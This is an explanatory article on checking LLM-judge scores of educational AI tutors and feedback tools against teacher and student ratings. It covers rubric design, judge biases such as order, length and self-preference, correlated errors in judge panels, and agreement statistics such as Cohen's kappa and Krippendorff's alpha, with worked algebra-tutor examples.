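# Checking LLM-judge scores of educational AI tools against teacher and student ratings

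## What do LLM judges, teachers and students each rate?

Educational AI tools produce text for learners and teachers, such as a reply to a pupil stuck on an equation, comments on an essay draft or a lesson plan. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that a developer prompts to score or compare these outputs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 rate answers from general chat assistants and compared its choices with those of human raters. Developers of classroom tools have since adopted the method. It is hard to establish whether a judge's scores match the ratings teachers and students would give the same output, because the three work from different information and often rate different qualities.

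The main reason to use a judge is volume. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges carried out 2.5 million evaluations in six months at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026), teachers rated 581 of the 144,790 comments that AI tools produced on students' drafts in a university writing course at Tohoku. Speed matters too. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) has 1,490 tutoring situations with a total of 15,220 marking criteria, so testing twelve models on the full set took more than 180,000 pass-or-fail decisions, and every new model adds another 15,220. RAND, the American research organisation, found that its best automated grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, for several orders of magnitude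 less time and money. That work concerned AI evaluation in general, and non-experts are a lower standard than teachers.

Rating a tool's output for its developers is a separate task from grading pupils' work for the pupils, although a developer may use the same model for both. How well a judge does one task is weak evidence of how well it does the other. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade high-school pupils' real exam solutions and AI-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the pupils' solutions and 12.8% of the AI-written ones, and the other three models also did worse on the pupils' work. The AI-written solutions imitated pupils, though, so the result does not show that judges are good at rating a tutor's replies.

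### How an LLM judge works

In this invented example, a pupil has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14. She writes 2x + 3 = 14, then 2x = 11, then x = 5.5. She puts 5.5 back into the original equation, gets 17 instead of 14, and asks the AI tutor whether she went wrong when she took away the 3. The tutor replies, "Well done for checking your answer. Look at your first line again. What does the 2 outside the bracket multiply?" Her mistake is in the first line, where the 2 should also multiply the 3, giving 2x + 6 = 14 and x = 4.

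The developer first chooses the item to be judged, here the tutor's reply, and decides how much context to include with it: the equation, the pupil's working, her question, her age, anything said earlier. Many of MagicSchool's judges get a single output without the user's input or the earlier turns, because Rohlfs and colleagues wanted to avoid overloading the model. A judge given only the tutor's reply could confirm that it is friendly and doesn't give the answer away, but could not tell whether the first line contains the slip.

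A rubric is the written criteria and scale that a judge or a human rater applies. For tutoring, it has to capture pedagogical quality, or how well a response supports learning, as distinct from whether the response is correct or pleasant to read. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reply can be fluent and correct and still fail to diagnose the pupil's misconception or suggest a next step. The paper uses four dimensions from a 2025 research competition on evaluating AI tutors: whether the reply identifies the mistake, whether it shows where the mistake is, whether it provides guidance, and whether the pupil can act on that guidance.

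Those dimensions apply to any reply. A developer can also write criteria for one situation at a time, as the subject experts behind TutorBench did. Each of their situations has between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria. A critical criterion carries a weight of 5 and an ordinary one a weight of 1, while a weight of −5 penalises harmful behaviour such as revealing the answer when the task was to give a hint. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that the reply meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A rubric of this type for the algebra reply might look like this:

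| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Points the pupil to the line with the slip | 5 | Yes |
| Asks a question the pupil can act on | 5 | Yes |
| Acknowledges that she checked her answer | 1 | Yes |
| Answers her question about taking away the 3 | 1 | No |
| States the solution, x = 4 | −5 | No |

The reply earns 11 of 12 points, or 0.92. If the tutor had added "so x = 4", the score would have fallen to 6 of 12, or 0.50.

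The developer then puts the item, context and rubric into a prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, which contains the question, the response, and instructions to act as an expert evaluator, reason step by step and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The judge returns a score and a written reason. At MagicSchool, the score is pass or fail, and each judge checks for one type of failure.

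A reviewer can check the judge's written reason for errors that the rating alone would hide. Burleigh (2025), in *LLM-As-A-Judge*, describes tests at The Learning Agency, an education consultancy, that used GPT-4o-mini to rate tutoring conversations. One conversation broke off after the student's final answer. The judge rated it "Good" because the tutor had not continued the discussion, mistaking a cut-off transcript for a teaching decision. Burleigh also found some reasons that were vague or unsupported by the conversation.

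The process so far is single scoring, in which the judge reads one reply and gives it one score. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same pupil and picks the better one or declares a tie. The second reply here might be "Your subtraction was fine. Try expanding the bracket again." Comparison suits a developer choosing between two versions of a tutor, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions. Five versions make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. Single scoring avoids that growth, but as Zheng and colleagues note, it can miss small differences between replies, and its absolute scores are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

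Either method can also use a reference answer. In 2023, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately. In education, the reference usually comes from a teacher or subject expert. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a judge that scores a reply from 0 to 5 by how many of the main teaching points in an expert's answer it covers. This works for explanations but suits hints less well, because a good hint deliberately leaves out much of the full answer.

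### Three raters, one reply

With the rubric above, a judge might return a score of 0.92 and the reason "directs the pupil to the incorrect expansion and asks a guiding question without revealing the solution".

Her teacher might give the same reply 3 out of 5. He knows that she can recite "multiply everything in the bracket" but still writes 2x + 3, so the tutor's question will probably lead her to recite the rule without correcting her answer. He would have asked her to try x = 1 in 2(x + 3) and in 2x + 3, see that they give 8 and 5, and work out why they differ.

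The pupil presses "unhelpful". She asked about taking away the 3, and nobody told her whether that step was right.

The judge, the teacher and the pupil each had different information, and none of them misread the reply. The judge had the text and a list of criteria. The teacher also drew on what he knew of the pupil and the curriculum. The pupil knew what she was stuck on, which she may have expressed badly or not at all. More text would help the judge only up to a point. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), two researchers tried to work out from transcripts of human maths tutoring why pupils had gone wrong. In 21 of 100 excerpts, they concluded that the dialogue held too little information for any diagnosis. The sample over-represented hard cases, so 21% is not a general rate, but a model reading the same transcripts would lack the same information.

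Expert raters also have preferences that a rubric may not include. *Howzat?* (2024) asked 35 of them what had guided their rankings of hints for novice programmers. Twenty-two mentioned conciseness, and 19 wanted hints that leave the student thinking rather than give the solution. Eleven disliked excessive praise. Only nine mentioned correctness, usually because they had seen a hint they thought was wrong.

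Students rate a hint by whether it meets their own need. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025), two experts rated hints from a GPT-4 tool on four attributes: whether the hint was correct, informative, comprehensible, and not so detailed that it did the student's thinking. The students who had received the hints could rate them only as "helpful" or "unhelpful". The experts approved 37 hints that the students rejected. Eight of these missed the student's main concern, as in the algebra example. In ten, the student seemed to want more detail than the experts thought good for learning, and in those cases it is much less obvious that the student's rating is the one to follow.

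### Three meanings of "the gap"

People who compare judges with human raters often speak of "the gap" between them. The word covers three separate things, and a developer who confuses them will try the wrong repair. Invented scores for four tutoring replies, on a scale of 1 to 5, show two of them:

| Reply | Teacher | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
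| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A level difference is the judge's average score minus the human average on the same items. For Judge A it is +1. Judge A is lenient but ranks the replies in the same order as the teacher, so subtracting a point from every score would remove the difference. Judge B has no level difference, but it never gives a reply the same score as the teacher, and its scores are uncorrelated with the teacher's. This is item-level disagreement, which adjusting the average can't correct. If a report gave only averages, Judge B would appear to agree perfectly with the teacher. Researchers therefore compare ratings item by item, using statistics such as Cohen's kappa that account for agreement by chance.

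In *ExplainRoute* (2026), three teaching assistants on a Java course and an LLM judge rated the same 200 explanations from an AI programming tutor. The assistants scored 0.27 points higher on average, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most of the difference in averages came from one of the tutor's five versions, from which the researchers had deliberately removed information about the student's state. On that version, the assistants averaged 3.92 and the judge 2.82. It supplied a fifth of the explanations, so it accounts for about 0.22 of the 0.27 points. Adding 0.27 to every judge score would have left a gap of 0.83 points on that version and made some of the good matches worse.

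The remaining sense of "the gap" is that raters may be rating different things. Researchers call the quality being rated the construct. Examples are helpfulness and good scaffolding, which is temporary support that lets a student do a task without receiving the answer. Two people can read the same hint with equal care and rate different constructs. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) give the example of one expert who labels a hint effective scaffolding and another who, on an equally defensible view of teaching, says it gives away the answer. They expect more of these disagreements over "high-inference" qualities, which a rater must interpret from context, than over things anyone can check, such as whether a tutor used the student's name.

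In the algebra example, the difference comes from the weights. If answering the pupil's question counted as critical, with a weight of 5, the same five decisions by the judge would earn the reply 11 of 16 points, and its score would drop from 0.92 to 0.69.

TutorBench was used to test ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to encourage deeper learning. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, study mode scored 46.9% and GPT-5 without it scored 55.3%. Srinivasa and colleagues attribute part of the gap to replies that stop partway to ask the student a question, because the criteria were written for complete responses. Study mode's complete answers also lost marks because they were more concise and so met fewer criteria. Yet the experts in *Howzat?* mentioned conciseness more than any other quality. They were ranking programming hints rather than answers across six subjects, so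 neither result refutes the other, but a tutor tuned to one standard could easily do worse on the other.

A rubric can also miss a quality. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 20 teachers and an LLM judge rate AI-made lesson activities on the same four criteria. The judge gave every system full marks on two of them. In their written comments, the teachers distinguished quite sharply between the systems by how creative the activities were and whether the worksheets were ready to use. The rubric covered neither quality, so the judge could have matched the teachers' scores on all four criteria and the developer would still have learned nothing about either one from those scores.

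## Why are a judge's scores not sufficient evidence by themselves?

Suppose that an LLM judge gives one version of the algebra tutor an average of 4.1 out of 5 and another version 3.8. The developer wants to release the version that helps more pupils correct their own mistakes. The case for checking the judge first has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A score supports a decision only if it tracks the quality on which the decision turns.
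2. Nothing in the judge's own output shows whether the score tracks that quality.
3. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the judge.

A judge's scores are useful only if they track the quality they are meant to measure. If a judge mostly rewards length, a 0.3-point lead for one tutor may only mean that its replies are longer. How accurate the scores must be depends on the decision. Choosing between versions of a tutor only requires the judge to rank them correctly, but blocking every reply that scores below 3 also requires the scores to be accurate in absolute terms.

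A judge returns a written reason with its score, and some systems add a probability, but neither is an independent check on the score. The same model produces all of these from the same reading of the reply, so a misreading tends to affect them all. In a conversation from *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a chemistry tutor asked a probing question and then answered it itself. The judge credited the tutor with scaffolding, citing the question as its reason, but the human label was zero. Probabilities can also mislead. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested Solar Decide, a model that returns a probability for each answer instead of text. On one set of questions, it was 90% sure of its verdicts on average but right in only 67% of cases. Detecting this gap required labels for the better answer to each question.

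A person who reads the judge's reasons will catch some errors, as Burleigh did with the transcript that broke off early, but that person is then supplying outside evidence. A judge's agreement with people on a general benchmark is also outside evidence, but it may concern the wrong quality. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on a benchmark of human preferences between chat answers and 20th on one that tests whether the judge can spot the correct answer.

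### Repeatability and correctness

A common check is to run the judge several times on the same items and see whether its scores change. Norman and colleagues note that many validation studies still report only this. It measures the wrong kind of error. One can write a judge's score for an item as

score = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is the score the item deserves, *b* is a systematic error and *e* is a random error that differs from run to run. Averaging *k* runs divides the variance of *e* by *k* and leaves *b* as it was. Stable scores show that *e* is small, but *b* could be any size.

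Qwen 3 8B is an extreme case of a judge that is consistent but biased. When Norman and colleagues reran it in spring 2026, it repeated its own verdicts with a reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges tested this way. The researchers had it choose between pairs of answers and showed it every pair in both orders, so neither position should have won more than half the time, but one won about 69% of the time.

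*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the same separation in essay grading. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine of the twelve met the study's standard for self-consistency with a single call. Yet on the same essays, Llama 3.3 70B's average was 219 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's. At most one of these averages can be at the right level, and repeating the calls would not show which. Across the twelve models, repeated scores for one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three calls would reduce that to about 25 but would not narrow the 219-point gap. These models were grading pupils' work rather than a tool's output, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

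### Preference for long and model-written text

A longer reply has more chances to satisfy a list of criteria and can look more thorough. Text written by a language model may also have an advantage because it is familiar to the judge. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) links judges' preference for their own output to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model.

*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a small but direct test in education. The MAGIC system comments on practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The researchers paired its comments with published human commentary on the same essays. For 12 pairs, two of the researchers chose the better feedback on five criteria, and a third settled their disagreements. OpenAI's o4-mini then served as the judge. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is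 perfect agreement.

| Which feedback… | Between the two humans | Between judge and adjudicated human choice |
|---|---|---|
| is more relevant to the essay | 0.750 | 0.182 |
| better highlights weaknesses | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| better highlights strengths | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| is more specific and actionable | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| is more helpful overall | 0.526 | 0.000 |
| Mean | 0.578 | 0.139 |

The two zeros are less informative than they look, because a rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero however often the other rater agrees. In the main experiment, o4-mini had preferred this version of MAGIC's feedback every time on those two criteria. Without those rows, the judge's mean is 0.23, still well below the humans'. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the judge favours model-written feedback. That is plausible, but MAGIC's comments were also longer, averaging 238 words against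 198, so length could explain some of the preference. With 12 pairs, one different choice changes raw agreement by eight percentage points.

LLM judges' preference for model-written text may be partly deserved. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), three researchers scored 360 pieces of programming feedback without knowing whether OpenAI's o1 or one of nine teaching assistants had written them. The researchers gave o1 8.5 out of 10, against an average of 7.9 for the assistants. An LLM judge exaggerated the difference, scoring o1's feedback higher than the researchers had and the assistants' feedback lower. The blinded human scores were needed to tell how much of o1's lead was deserved.

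A judge may favour its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers that included their own. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

The same preference can lead judges to reject good human feedback. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that judges accepted only 88% of human comments on student essays as accurate and helpful. The researchers read all 448 rejected comments. Some deserved rejection, such as "same comment as earlier", but judges had also rejected brief, legitimate corrections and warm personal praise, which are both less common in model output. Others pointed out contradictions that were visible only in the full essay, but the judge had been given only an excerpt.

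Judges differ in how length affects their scores. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges tested favoured longer text, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve judges with human raters, and on most criteria the majority of judges favoured the longer response more than the humans did. Subtracting the same length penalty from every judge's scores would therefore make some judges' scores less accurate.

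### Order effects and leniency

In pairwise comparison, a judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. If a developer always puts the new version of a tutor first, a judge that favors the first answer will make new versions look better than they are. The size of this effect varies a lot, even between models from the same company. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one position won 62.5% of the time. Developers can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgments.

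A judge's leniency often comes from borderline cases that the rubric doesn't settle. The judge in *EduFair-Bench* was told to be conservative when deciding whether a tutor had given away the answer, but not when scoring scaffolding or whether the student could act on the reply. On those two qualities, it was slightly more generous than the human annotators. Comprehensive feedback seems especially likely to get a generous score. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared ratings by six models with those of learners. Among the large disagreements, a model's rating was more than one point above the learners' in 92 cases and more than one point below in only one. Feedback in the "coverage" category accounted for 34 of the 92.

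Whether an LLM judge scores too high or too low depends on the model, the task and the wording of the rubric, so a correction from one setting can't safely be applied in another. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed the grades that three models had given to 3,041 answers in computer science courses at a Spanish university. On a scale from 0 to 10, Qwen-flash averaged 1.28 points above the instructor and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.55 below, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was almost level. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges were stricter than the human reference, and MagicSchool's judges wrongly flagged many acceptable outputs.

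### Sub-scores that move together

An LLM judge's scores on several criteria may provide little more information than a single score would. The models that Zhao and colleagues studied gave three separate scores, one for coverage and accuracy, one for reasoning, and one for terminology, but the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. For Qwen-flash, the other two scores predicted about 98% of the variation in the coverage score.

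*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, describes criteria entanglement, in which a judge scores several dimensions together and its assessment of one can affect its assessment of another. Each added dimension creates more opportunities for this. For example, a judge might give a tutoring tool's reply 4 for diagnosis, 4 for guidance and 4 for tone because it rated the reply well overall. The developer would then see no sign that the diagnosis was poor.

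High correlations don't prove entanglement, however. Students who cover more of a topic probably also reason better about it, and the instructors in this dataset gave only one overall grade, so we can't tell how closely three human sub-scores would have correlated. People also let a general impression colour their separate ratings (the halo effect). Sunkavalli removed the part of the correlation that overall essay quality explains and compared judges with trained human raters on the same two sets of essays. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters. Scoring each dimension in a separate call cut the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models.

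### Have stronger models reduced these errors?

Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They started with pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed a detail that should not affect the verdict, and counted how many verdicts flipped. They then subtracted the flips that occurred when they sent the same prompt again, so that random error would not be counted as bias.

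Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of one older judge's verdicts and 21% of the other's, but at most 6% of any newer judge's. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges penalized them, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer when it was padded. The newer judges were no less sensitive to emotional tone and invented citations than the older ones. Averaged over the padding and tone tests, accuracy fell from 94% to 77% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 97% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

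Those losses may overstate the problem. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the altered answers and may have made them less clear as well as more emotional, in which case a judge would be right to mark them down. But these pairs had a known better answer, and Lukassen and colleagues suspect that tone and style could matter more without one, as when a judge rates how helpful an explanation is. Tutoring usually has no known better answer, and encouragement is also part of the tool's job.

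The evidence on length is also mixed. Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning, for any of 21 judges. But they used one general rubric. *PRIMEAPE*, which compared judges with humans on each criterion, did find a preference for length. Order effects are the only bias here that a developer using a recent model can probably stop worrying about, and they are still easy to check for.

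### Circular validation

A judge's errors are harder to notice when related models are used to train, score and revise a tutor. For example, a developer might train a small tutoring model on conversations written by a large model, score the tutor with a judge from the large model's family, and revise the tutor until its score rises. If models in that family overrate a certain style, the tutor learns the style from the conversations, the judge scores it too highly, and each revision adds more of it. The higher score then shows only that the tutor's output has more of the features the judge rates highly.

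Chen and colleagues describe an early case, a 2024 study by Scarlatos and others in which GPT-4 wrote feedback on middle-school maths and was also the main evaluator. Its feedback received near-perfect scores on all five criteria and scored far higher than the teachers' feedback on two. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had inflated its own results, even though it agreed with human evaluators 76% of the time. The comparison also favoured GPT-4 because the teachers had written their feedback without seeing the criteria.

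In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges score two small models trained as dental hygiene coaches. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all 4,000 training conversations, including the student's questions and the model feedback. No dental hygiene expert checked the conversations or graded the coaches. No judge met the researchers' criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data, but that test compares judges with one another, so it would miss a bias they all share. The researchers therefore treat their procedure as a way to choose candidates for expert review and don't claim that the scores are clinically valid.

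Teachers' ratings can show whether an AI tool's internal checks improve its output. One of the lesson planners built by Wang and colleagues used five agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last agent checked each activity and could order revisions. Teachers rated its activities 9.05 out of 11 on average, compared with 9.55 for activities from a single simple prompt. The difference could be due to chance, but the teachers' ratings showed no gain from the extra checking.

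### Can a panel of judges replace people?

A developer could ask several judges and take the majority verdict, which reduces random error and dilutes the quirks of any single model. If the judges' mistakes were independent, a large panel of fairly good judges would almost never be wrong. The benefit of a panel therefore depends on how often its judges make the same mistakes on the same items.

A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

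*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth *n* independent judges when *ρ* = 0, but only one when *ρ* = 1. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured *ρ* for three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better answer in 91% to 93% of cases on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On a second benchmark, about the safety of answers, the majority verdict was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual judges.

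In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel on a language task in which 100 people had labelled every item. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority on only 90.9% of items, while independent judges would be expected to match it on over 99.9%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges. On a second set of items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the full panel, but a developer would need the human labels to know which judge to pick.

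Using more varied judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was still slightly less accurate on the first benchmark than that of the three leading models alone, because the added judges made more mistakes.

Neither panel rated tutoring replies or lesson plans, where judges might share more or fewer errors. To find out, a developer needs items whose correct ratings are already known, because otherwise they can't tell a shared error from a shared correct answer. For pedagogical quality, people have to provide those ratings.

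## How is the gap calculated, and how small must it be?

To measure the gap, a developer has people and the judge rate the same items and counts where they differ. In this invented example, a teacher and an LLM judge have each accepted or rejected 200 replies from the algebra tutor:

| | Teacher accepts | Teacher rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 145 | 35 | 180 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 15 | 20 |
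| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The judge and the teacher agree on 160 of the 200 replies, or 80%. Accepting every reply unread would have matched the teacher's verdict 75% of the time. The teacher rejected 50 replies, and the judge rejected only 15 of those. If the developer relied on the judge to block bad replies, the other 35 would reach pupils.

Each figure that a developer can take from these counts answers a different question:

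| Figure | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 160 / 200 | 80% | How often do the two verdicts match? |
| Cohen's kappa | see below | 0.33 | How far does the match exceed chance? |
| Pass rates | 180 / 200 and 150 / 200 | 90% and 75% | What share of replies does each accept? |
| Level difference | 90% − 75% | +15 points | Is the judge lenient or strict on average? |
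| Detection rate | 15 / 50 | 30% | How many bad replies does the judge catch? |
| Correct flags | 15 / 20 | 75% | When the judge rejects a reply, how often does the teacher agree? |

Two judges can share one of these values and differ on the rest. Another judge that accepted 20 replies the teacher rejected, and rejected 20 the teacher accepted, would also agree with the teacher on 80% of replies. But its pass rate would equal the teacher's, it would reject 30 of the 50 replies the teacher rejected, and its kappa would be 0.47.

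### The formulas

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The judge accepts 90% of the replies and the teacher 75%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of replies and both would reject 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%, so they would agree on 70%. That leaves 30 percentage points to gain, and the judge and teacher gained 10 of them:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33

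Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits accept-or-reject verdicts, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that gives 4 where the teacher gives 5 is much closer than one that gives 1. Weighted kappa attaches a penalty to each pair of scores:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*O*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*E*<sub>ij</sub>

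*O*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of items that the judge scored *i* and the human scored *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance. The usual penalty is *w*<sub>ij</sub> = (*i* − *j*)², so a gap of four points carries 16 times the penalty of a gap of one. With only two categories, weighted and plain kappa are identical.

The four replies scored earlier by Judge A and Judge B show the effect. Judge A scored every reply one point higher than the teacher did. Its plain kappa is −0.23, because no score matches exactly. Its weighted kappa is 0.71, because the average squared gap is 1, compared with the 3.5 expected by chance. Judge B's average squared gap is 2.5, the same as expected by chance, so its weighted kappa is 0.

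Researchers compare level differences across scales using the standardised mean difference, which is the level difference divided by the standard deviation of the human ratings or by a pooled standard deviation. If accept counts as 1 and reject as 0, the teacher's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the judge's standardised mean difference is 0.15 / 0.43 = 0.35.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

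α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha can be calculated with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with either categories or ordered scores, so it suits a project in which five teachers have each rated a different part of the sample. For the 200 replies, α = 1 − 0.200 / 0.289 = 0.31. This is slightly below kappa because alpha pools all the ratings to calculate chance disagreement, so a difference between the raters' pass rates lowers it.

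Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the items. When no items tie,

*r*<sub>s</sub> = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the gap between an item's two ranks. Judge A has a rank correlation of 1 and Judge B of 0. The measure ignores any level difference. It also reveals little about accept-or-reject verdicts, where most items tie, but it is useful for comparing rankings of whole tools.

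### When nearly every reply passes

Kappa and alpha depend on how common failures are as well as how good the judge is. The table shows this for a hypothetical judge that rejects 80% of the replies the teacher rejects and accepts 90% of those the teacher accepts. The judge rates 200 replies from a poor tutor and 200 from a good one.

| | Teacher rejects 100 | Teacher rejects 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies caught | 80 | 8 |
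| Acceptable replies rejected | 10 | 19 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The judge is equally skilled in both columns, yet its kappa nearly halves while its raw agreement rises. With the good tutor, chance alone would produce 83% agreement. That leaves only 17 percentage points to gain above chance, and the 19 false alarms remove much of that gain. In a more extreme case, the judge and the teacher each reject five of 200 replies, with none in common. They agree on 95% of replies, but their kappa is −0.03.

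A low kappa for a very good tutor may therefore mean only that failures are rare. Raw agreement would be a worse measure, since a judge that accepted everything from the good tutor would score 95%. It is safest to publish the four counts with the detection and false-alarm rates, which stay at 80% and 10% in both columns.

Real ratings can be this lopsided. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) examined expert ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and 89% of those ratings were the top score of 5. A rater who gave 5 almost every time could match the experts on nearly 89% of summaries and still have a correlation near zero. Of the six models tested, only the small Mistral 7B gave 5 about as often as the experts. The paper's measure ranked Mistral first on that dataset, although its scores had a correlation of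 only 0.12 with the experts', compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o.

### Ranking tools and rating replies

A judge can be poor at rating single replies and still rank whole tools correctly. Suppose that the 200 replies came from four versions of the tutor, with 50 replies each:

| Version | Teacher accepts | Judge accepts | Replies on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 45 (90%) | 48 (96%) | 45 |
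| X | 40 (80%) | 46 (92%) | 40 |
| Y | 35 (70%) | 44 (88%) | 39 |
| Z | 30 (60%) | 42 (84%) | 36 |

The columns add up to the same totals as before, so overall kappa is still 0.33. Within single versions it ranges from 0.19 to 0.37. Yet the judge ranks the four versions in the same order as the teacher, so the system-level rank correlation is 1. Ranking the versions correctly requires only that the judge accept fewer replies as quality falls, even if it rejects different replies from the teacher, and many item-level errors cancel out in the averages. The judge does shrink the differences between versions, so a 10-point gap in the teacher's pass rate appears as a 4-point gap in the judge's.

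Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar split in real ratings. Five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them all, and trained people rated a sample of 60. The judge's ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking. Its average score for each model was higher than the human average, by a mean of 0.91 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

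Of the judge's scores, coherence correlated most strongly with overall human ratings of the five models, at 0.67. But the coherence score was the same for 59 of the 60 sampled items, so a developer could not have used it to find a bad interpretation. The ranking evidence is also weak, because with only five models a correlation of 0.60 could easily be luck (*p* = 0.28). Han and colleagues recommend using such a judge to eliminate poor models and having people choose among the rest. The judge and the human raters agreed on which two models were worst, although they ranked those two in opposite order.

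System-level agreement can also fail when item-level agreement looks adequate. If most of the difference between the judge's and the human raters' average scores comes from one version of a tool, as in the *ExplainRoute* comparison, ranking the versions by the judge's averages can put that version in the wrong position.

### Fixed cut-offs

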